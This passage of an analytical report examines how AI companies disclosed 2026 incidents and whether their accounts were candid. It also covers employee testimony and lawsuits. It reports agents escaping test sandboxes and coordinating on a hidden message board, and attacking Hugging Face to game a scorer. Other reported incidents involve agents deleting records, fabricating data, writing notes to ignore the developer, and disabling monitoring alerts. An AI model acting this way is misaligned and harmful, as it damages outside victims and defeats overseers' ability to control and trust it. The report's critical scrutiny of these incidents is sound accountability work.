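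Google and OpenAI described their errors in detail when the harm seemed to be embarrassment or bad advice, whereas Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI (in the Raine case) admitted much less when children were involved and lawsuits were likely or already filed. The companies may have feared that a confession would invite litigation, as Benoit warns, or the cause of a strange picture may simply be easier to identify than the cause of a death. Seven responses from five companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

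These cases also do not show that a good response restores trust. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 500 million in April 2025 to 800 million in October. The company's candid second explanation may have helped, but the update lasted only a few days, and many users may never have noticed it or may have forgotten it by the summer. They may also have kept using ChatGPT because it was useful, whatever they thought of the company. Journalists and academics choose memorable crises to study, so companies that answered well and saw their critics lose interest are probably missing from the comparison.

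xAI's experience is a warning against judging a response by what happens to the business. Two days after its July apology, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and in January 2026, while regulators were protesting about the images, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. Neither the department nor the investors had to believe xAI's explanations to expect a useful product or a good return.

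Outsiders can check a product change better than they can check its effect on trust. Reuters reporters repeated their requests after X announced its restrictions, and anyone with access to a public chatbot can do the same. But this method can't verify promises about how companies make decisions. For example, it can't show whether a tester can now delay a ChatGPT release or who reviews Grok's instructions.

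## Case reports: the 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems

Outsiders cannot repeat a test that went wrong inside an AI company, as they could with Reuters' test of Grok. They hear of it only if the company discloses it, a victim notices or somebody leaks it. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had to explain why their AI agents had entered other people's computer systems. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the victim, the developer and outside investigators each published an account.

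### The Hugging Face attack, as the public learned of it

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. The company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate through an improvised message board and to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

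| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 26 August |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the message board, and they let the tests continue | 26 August |
| Early July | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the affected system, which clears the board, and restarts the tests | 5 August |
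| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | Same day |
| 16 or 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | 5 August |
| 19–20 July | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were the attackers | 21 July, in part |
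| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility | Same day |
| 28 July | OpenAI corrects which models and accounts were involved | Same day |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | Same day |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the attack ended. The company told users that an autonomous AI agent system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and advised them to replace their access tokens. It said it had gone to the police and admitted that it had not finished checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. Coombs would approve of the protective advice. The post also promoted Hugging Face's business. Its staff reported that commercial models had refused to analyse the attack records because the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so they used an open-weight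 model, the kind that Hugging Face hosts.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI staff gave on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

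OpenAI went public quickly, the next day. But OpenAI (2026) titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which makes the attacker's developer and the victim sound like colleagues with a shared problem. The text did admit that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack. Directly after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, which the team noticed eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had begun. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face, when it had needed Hugging Face to connect that activity to the attack.

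### What the later accounts corrected

Demands for more detail followed at once. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and departed co-founder John Schulman, who both asked the company to publish much more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided reporters' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

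OpenAI's corrections of 28 July made the incident look less serious in one respect and more serious in another. The company had first attributed the attack partly to "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a product about to go on sale. It now said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had shut down. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests.

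The explanation of the motive changed too. OpenAI had written in July that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. After Hugging Face published a fuller account in late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered the work cheating. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found otherwise in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. These agents already knew how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

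The most damaging additions concerned what OpenAI's staff had known. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that staff traced a 27 June alert to the board but decided not to stop the test. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know that the board existed. Some employees had information that never reached the people who needed it, which is a failure in the part of crisis communication that Coombs places before any public statement.

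In Coombs's terms, OpenAI's account moved from something that looks like an accident, an attack through previously unknown software flaws, to something that looks preventable, an attack that followed seven weeks of warnings. Its two explanations of the over-flattering GPT-4o update had moved in the same direction. OpenAI also admitted that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for similar rule-breaking. But it was inconsistent about blame. The technical report, as Axios quotes it, says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The blog post that summarised the report on the same day says they "should have", and only that wording concedes a mistake.

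OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This reassuring claim deserves less credit than the admissions, because OpenAI had improved the system using hindsight from the same incident. The result is therefore weak evidence that the system would catch a different one.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents and contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's shorter account. Wijk and colleagues partly filled the first gap by reporting that OpenAI had told the agents to use one specified method and warned them that other approaches would fail, so the agents could not have thought that everything was allowed.

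### What the investigators were allowed to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the three investigators, had posted 13 questions about the incident on X while OpenAI was still saying little, so the company did not simply pick friendly investigators. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

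The terms were narrow in other ways. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings of late May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The agreement limited the team to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had investigated itself. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding, but CrowdStrike was OpenAI's own adviser. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends largely on OpenAI. It is probably true, since a company has little reason to invent its own negligence, but outsiders cannot tell whether there were other warnings.

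OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and one of those notes concerns how the main model was trained and used. The investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. To read so many transcripts in six days, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose agents had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

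Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, complained that as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. They overstate the point a little, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 events in its own records. But Hugging Face could see only its own side, so they are right about what happened inside OpenAI, unless prosecutors obtain the records. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August. METR has asked for less. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation.

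### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs, found all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

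Anthropic could probably have kept these incidents secret, so disclosing them is better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's admission, which came after the victim had published and gone to the police. Anthropic's explanation was less impressive. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, and because of a misunderstanding Claude had internet access although Anthropic's instructions said it did not. Claude therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the testing arrangements were more at fault than the model. It also distinguished its case from OpenAI's, saying that its models had not broken out of anything and that its newest one had stopped when it realised the target was real.

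Much of this took place over about six weeks. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had opened the connection on purpose, so a misconfiguration could not explain the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, also identified two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

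In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, since it had relied on what Claude wrote. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had cited the newest model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, but that decision may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most replays. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted records at one of the organisations, which the July post had not mentioned.

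The September assessment included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August because it was preparing material for METR, the outside group that will investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's initial agreement runs for eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

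A company that reports within a week of finding a problem cannot know everything, and Anthropic blamed its early overconfidence on its wish to disclose quickly. But it could have disclosed just as quickly without saying what Claude believed. At both companies, the victims and dates in the first account mostly held up, but the stated cause changed to one that was worse for the company. Readers have reason to give more weight to a first disclosure's account of what happened than to its explanation of why.

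### Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August and attributed it to a contractor's misconfiguration. Benoit would class this as shifting the blame. The explanation may be accurate, but Meta was responsible for what it let a contractor do with its models. Anthropic also depended on another firm, but wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Google commented in September, only after a press report, though that doesn't prove it meant to hide the incident.

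OpenAI was the slowest to notify a victim. On 18 June one of its agents entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the event. It was unaware of the entry for part of that time, but after noticing it, the company waited at least ten days. Within three days of finding its own incidents, Anthropic had told the organisations it could reach. Late notice to a victim is worse than late publication, because the victim can't look for damage or close the security gap in the meantime.

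At a hearing in October, OpenAI called its response "not good enough". This frank phrase concedes incompetence rather than bad faith, and people readily forgave that kind of admission in Kim and colleagues' accountant experiment. The phrase does not explain why the report took so long, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether the company had been slow or reluctant.

### Six more incidents, and a deadline

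On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). Only some involved outside services. One model searched public code for other people's exposed access keys, and fabricated earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. Others uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. An unreleased model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then launching, wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developer's messages.

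OpenAI also set itself deadlines. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams assign to a category. OpenAI promised to publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may issue an early notice about them but has not promised one by any date. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare entry would both have been complex cases, so the firmest deadlines apply to cases in which outsiders have the least at stake.

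Outsiders will also struggle to check the deadlines, because only OpenAI knows when an employee flagged a case and how the teams classified it. The next public case is encouraging. On Sunday 20 September, an agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI published a report by Friday 25 September, within six business days even counting from the event itself. One case is too few to show that the system works, and this one came while reporters and legislators were watching OpenAI closely.

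Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no disclosure standard. He is right that the law requires little, since California's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most break-ins by agents. He blamed the incidents on both weak controls and models that had improved faster than OpenAI expected. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts put more weight on the controls and think basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents.

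### What the pauses stopped

Both companies announced that they had paused some of their work, and both times the headlines described a bigger pause than the company had.

| Announcement | How the press summarised it | What the company said it had stopped | What fell outside the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Paused AI training for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests, and Astra work that met new security rules |
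| Anthropic, 31 August | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, outside cyber tests and, briefly, its own | Lower-risk environments |
| OpenAI, late September | Paused training of its latest models | Other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use" on its most capable models | Less capable models, and perhaps work without tools |

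The headline of Forlini (2026) is *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, but OpenAI's own wording covered only one stage of training, for models it meant to release. Read literally, it would not have covered the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never intended to release that model and had already shut it down. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI wrote that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. On 26 August it said its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run two days later, according to its September post, *Path to Astra*.

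Anthropic's wording was also narrower than that of Nolan (2026), who reported in Fortune that the company had "paused training of unreleased models". Anthropic wrote that it had paused the higher-risk environments, or simulated training tasks, and that most of this training had since resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) relays the company's statement to reporters, which was accurate on this point. The article then describes how Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That move was part of an effort that began in April, and most of the teams had met their targets by early summer, but a reader would take it for a response to the July incidents. Anthropic's post gives these dates, though it opens by promising to describe changes made "over the past month".

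OpenAI's September announcement does not make clear whether "with tool-use" applies only to inference (running a finished model) or also to training and evaluation. If it applies to all three, training without tools could have continued. The sources also disagree about the reason for the pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that got round the internet restriction, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

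OpenAI said that the August measures had come at significant cost and had delayed its research. That is plausible, but the company did not publish a list of the runs it had stopped or the schedule it would otherwise have followed. Outsiders can compare a pause with its announcement only by reading the announcement's exact wording, which reached far fewer people than the headlines did.

### Unusual openness, or disclosure under pressure

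The table omits Google, because the press was first to disclose that case.

| Incident | Who disclosed it first | Delay | Cause or fault the company named | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI followed ten days after the attack began, one day after learning of its part | Unknown software flaws; later also its training and missed warnings | Hugging Face; METR and Redwood, on the agents' behaviour |
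| Anthropic's first three, from April | Anthropic, 30 July | At least three months after the earliest, six days after finding them | Misconfigured tests; later also the models' reasoning and recklessness | METR, by agreement |
| Anthropic's fourth, January | Anthropic, September | About eight months | The same | METR, by agreement |
| Meta's | Meta, 5 August | 15 days after OpenAI's disclosure | A contractor's misconfiguration | Not part of METR's reviews |
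| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, to the government, 10 September | 84 days | Its own response, "not good enough" | Questions at the October hearing |
| OpenAI's six further cases | OpenAI, 16 September | Up to 11 months | Weak controls; models that improved faster than expected | Not part of METR's review |

These companies told the public a great deal by the standards of other industries. Facebook kept quiet about Cambridge Analytica for more than two years, whereas OpenAI took one day to admit its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues call their access "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They have a reason to be gracious because they would like more such access, but they also listed everything they could not check.

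Sceptics can point out that OpenAI spoke after its victim had, Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI spoke, Meta spoke after both, and Google spoke after the press had. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* says OpenAI's investigation and reforms seem "the least that the company can do", given what its agents could now do. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but his judgement doesn't depend on favouring either company.

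Both descriptions are accurate, but of different disclosures. OpenAI's admission on 21 July and Google's in September are weak evidence of honesty, because the news was already out or likely to come out. The missed warnings of May, Anthropic's fourth incident and most of OpenAI's six further cases would probably have stayed secret if the companies had said nothing. Anthropic also reported that one of its new monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. A company interested only in its image would have had little reason to publish that.

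Most of the delay came from companies not looking for incidents, rather than from keeping known ones secret. Anthropic took months to find its first three incidents and six days to publish them. Companies often say after a crisis that they have found nothing else, but such a statement is only as informative as the search behind it. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its review had so far found no other activity of similar severity or scale. The agent had entered the Medicare portal 40 days earlier, and OpenAI did not yet know. Even Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs missed a break-in.

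### Rehearsals for a disaster

In October 2026 Axios reported that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI incident. According to Digital Trends' summary of the report, the scenarios centre on a cyberattack that disrupts banks, internet connections, electricity or water, after either an agent escapes from a test or criminals misuse a public model. Several insiders expected a major incident within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises explore various scenarios without treating them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

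The insiders' remarks to Axios agree with the companies' public warnings, including Amodei's in September. This is modest evidence that the warnings are sincere, because an executive who thought they were just advertising would have little reason to spend time on private rehearsals. The evidence isn't stronger because the insiders were speaking to a reporter and knew their remarks would be published.

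Much of the reported planning concerns politics. The executives expect the public to turn against them and want to be ready to brief Congress before legislators write a law in anger. They think real regulation has little chance of passing now, but they want to influence whatever lawmakers consider after a disaster. Legislators would need expert advice then, and few people outside the companies could explain what had happened. But the advice would come from the companies whose products might be to blame, and they would have prepared it in advance.

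The 2026 incidents suggest other things worth rehearsing, such as telling victims quickly and passing warnings between teams. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A drill of that rule would test the step that went wrong on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the agents' message board but let the tests continue.

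## Evidence from employees and from lawsuits

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board that the company's agents were using. An alert led staff to it again on 27 June, but the public didn't hear about either discovery until 26 August. Employees are often the first who can notice when a company's statements don't match its practice. But most of them see only part of the company, and grievances, loyalties, shares or contracts may affect what they say about it. In a lawsuit, lawyers can test employees' accounts under oath and against internal documents.

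### The board's charge against Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors were well placed to judge, since Altman was supposed to keep them informed, but they gave no examples that outsiders could check. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

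The employees' letter is weak evidence that Altman had been candid. Few signers had seen his dealings with the board, and his dismissal endangered a planned sale in which staff could have sold their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever also signed the letter, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's finances. These findings don't contradict the original charge, because a chief executive can mislead his directors without a law firm concluding that he must be removed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in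 a podcast that May that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She had first-hand knowledge but also a grievance, because she had clashed with him over her research paper.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of false advertising and breach of charitable trust, among other things. The testimony and private notes from the case are more useful evidence of candour than his accusations. Questioned under oath by Musk's lawyers in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that before the dismissal he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also testified that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. The memo makes the board's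 charge more credible than it was in 2023, but the directors had read it, so their judgment was not fully independent of Sutskever's. Both Sutskever and Murati have since founded rival companies, although Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

The judge who sent the case to trial in January 2026 also quoted private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made in 2017. Brockman wrote that if the founders said they were committed to remaining a non-profit and changed the structure three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted selectively and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. The notes show that Brockman recognised the risk of making a false promise, but not that he made one.

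### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is good evidence that he thought he had something important to say, but it doesn't show that his criticisms were correct.

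Altman answered the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares, some of which Altman had signed. Executives do sign long legal documents without reading them closely, so he may have been telling the truth. His answer also admitted carelessness while denying bad faith, the combination that the students in Kim and colleagues' study forgave most readily. OpenAI apologised for not changing the wording sooner and released most former employees from the promise.

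While the agreements were in force, outsiders could learn little from former employees' silence. Suppose that without the agreements, the chance of no departing safety researcher publicly criticising a company would be 80% if the company were careful and 20% if it were careless. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that the company was careful would raise that estimate to 80% after hearing no criticism. If the agreements raised the chances of silence to 95% and 90%, the same reader would raise the estimate only to 51%.

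### The dismissals of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they answered the accusation in a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at the company.

They deny having leaked the information behind a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They write that the article undermined their own attempt to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. By their account, she had asked for the access to be removed, the IT department had failed to act, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. They say that Korbak, as OpenAI's contact for METR during the Hugging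 Face investigation, tried to follow policies that the company was still writing, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them with outsiders and kept his managers informed.

In their letter, the three accept that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with people outside OpenAI and that Wang opened a message she shouldn't have seen, so the two sides may agree about much of what happened and disagree about whether the rules allowed it. Wang's requests to the IT department, the managers' replies to Balesni and the policy in force at the time would settle most of the argument. OpenAI has ordinary reasons not to publish personnel records, but until it does, the only detailed account comes from the people it dismissed.

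Korbak and colleagues also have ties to the organisations whose access they defend. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. They know better than most people what outside evaluators need, but they are also recommending former colleagues. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did engage METR in November, so it did not end that work. But the task was narrower than METR had proposed, and none of the four assessors received the employee-like access Altman had promised. The fear about reduced access was therefore largely right, though the dismissals may not have been the cause.

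An insider's account deserves the most weight when it describes what the person saw or did, such as how much computing power a team received, and less when it explains why executives acted as they did. A former employee who still holds shares loses money if the company suffers, so criticism from that person is more persuasive than praise. Praise is more persuasive when it comes from someone who has founded a competitor. If ten former employees repeat what one colleague told them, their accounts should count as one.

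### Legal protection for employees who report a danger

California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting that it has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with authority over the employee. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

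Because the act also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, an employee who knows that a system card misstates such a risk is protected if they report it. The act does not protect employees who tell a journalist or an outside evaluator, so it would probably not have helped Korbak and Balesni if OpenAI dismissed them for what they told outsiders. It also doesn't cover engineers whose jobs don't involve safety risks, though California's general labour law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

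Federal securities law also gives employees a financial incentive to report violations. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and it forbids companies to obstruct reports. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up such awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make disclosures. The prospect of an award gives employees a reason to exaggerate, but the SEC pays only after it wins or settles a case.

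### California's complaint against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of having "misled and endangered the public". His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains the details. The table compares OpenAI's assurances, as the state paraphrases them, with the facts the state alleges.

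| What OpenAI assured the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to prevent them from breaking out and causing damage | Agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and others entered code databases, public websites and foreign government health databases |
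| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed safeguards when training and experimenting, and went on testing despite evidence that its protections were inadequate |

The exact wording of the assurances will matter. The attack wouldn't disprove a statement that OpenAI was working towards secure test environments, but the unheeded alert of 27 June would probably disprove a claim that staff constantly watched every test. The phrase "ignored or missed" also covers two different accusations, since missing a warning is incompetence and ignoring one is closer to bad faith. OpenAI's own report describes some of each. The staff who let the tests continue knew about the message board, but the leaders who later restarted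 them did not.

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an article labelled as AI-assisted, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to run the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework. This allegation would be easier to check, because a court could compare the framework with OpenAI's records without deciding what "appropriate" means.

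The state makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and treats a statement as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, so a judgment against the company would not by itself mean it had lied. The second claim is public nuisance, which means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim concerns what OpenAI did, so the state could win it even if all the company's statements were accurate.

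Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property it obtained through unfair competition. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation oversees.

### What the 80 incidents are

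The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". In a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office's phrase "at least 80 cyber incidents". But the figure is a count of the times OpenAI reported losing control of agents, and IBTimes UK points out that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may be as minor as an agent uploading a file to the wrong website.

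The figure matters for judging OpenAI's candour because NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that it is higher than the number the company had disclosed publicly. Whether OpenAI concealed anything depends on how it defined a loss of control and how many cases it considered serious enough to publish. The state says the company has refused to give detailed information about the cases. A list with a date and a one-line description of each case would answer most of the question and probably reveal little that could help an attacker.

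### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that California seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He said that since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. He also denied that the company had stonewalled the state. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports his reply that OpenAI had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as that attack.

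Other developers' agents have broken into outside systems. That is a fair defence of OpenAI's engineering, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's descriptions of its testing were false. It also isn't clear that Bonta is ignoring competitors, since TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well.

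The two sides also disagree about what cooperation means. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI responded to subpoenas with a little public information, some "self-serving" blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Both sides' descriptions may be accurate, since a company can hold several briefings and still hand over few documents. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's reply, as reported by NPR, does not address that accusation.

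Bonta, an elected official, also has an audience to persuade. Six days after suing OpenAI, he told readers of his newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court had yet ruled on that claim. Other officials have made clear mistakes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI never released it.

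### What the lawsuits may bring to light

Much of California's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's early October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company's description of the July attack as a "warning shot". Other developers may conclude from this that it is safer to publish less. A court could reduce this danger by lowering penalties for companies that disclose incidents promptly, while still penalising false assurances they gave beforehand.

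The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. Florida made this distinction more explicit when it sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's office describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. The office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations on information and belief. Like any outsider, it can read what a company says but has to infer what it did.

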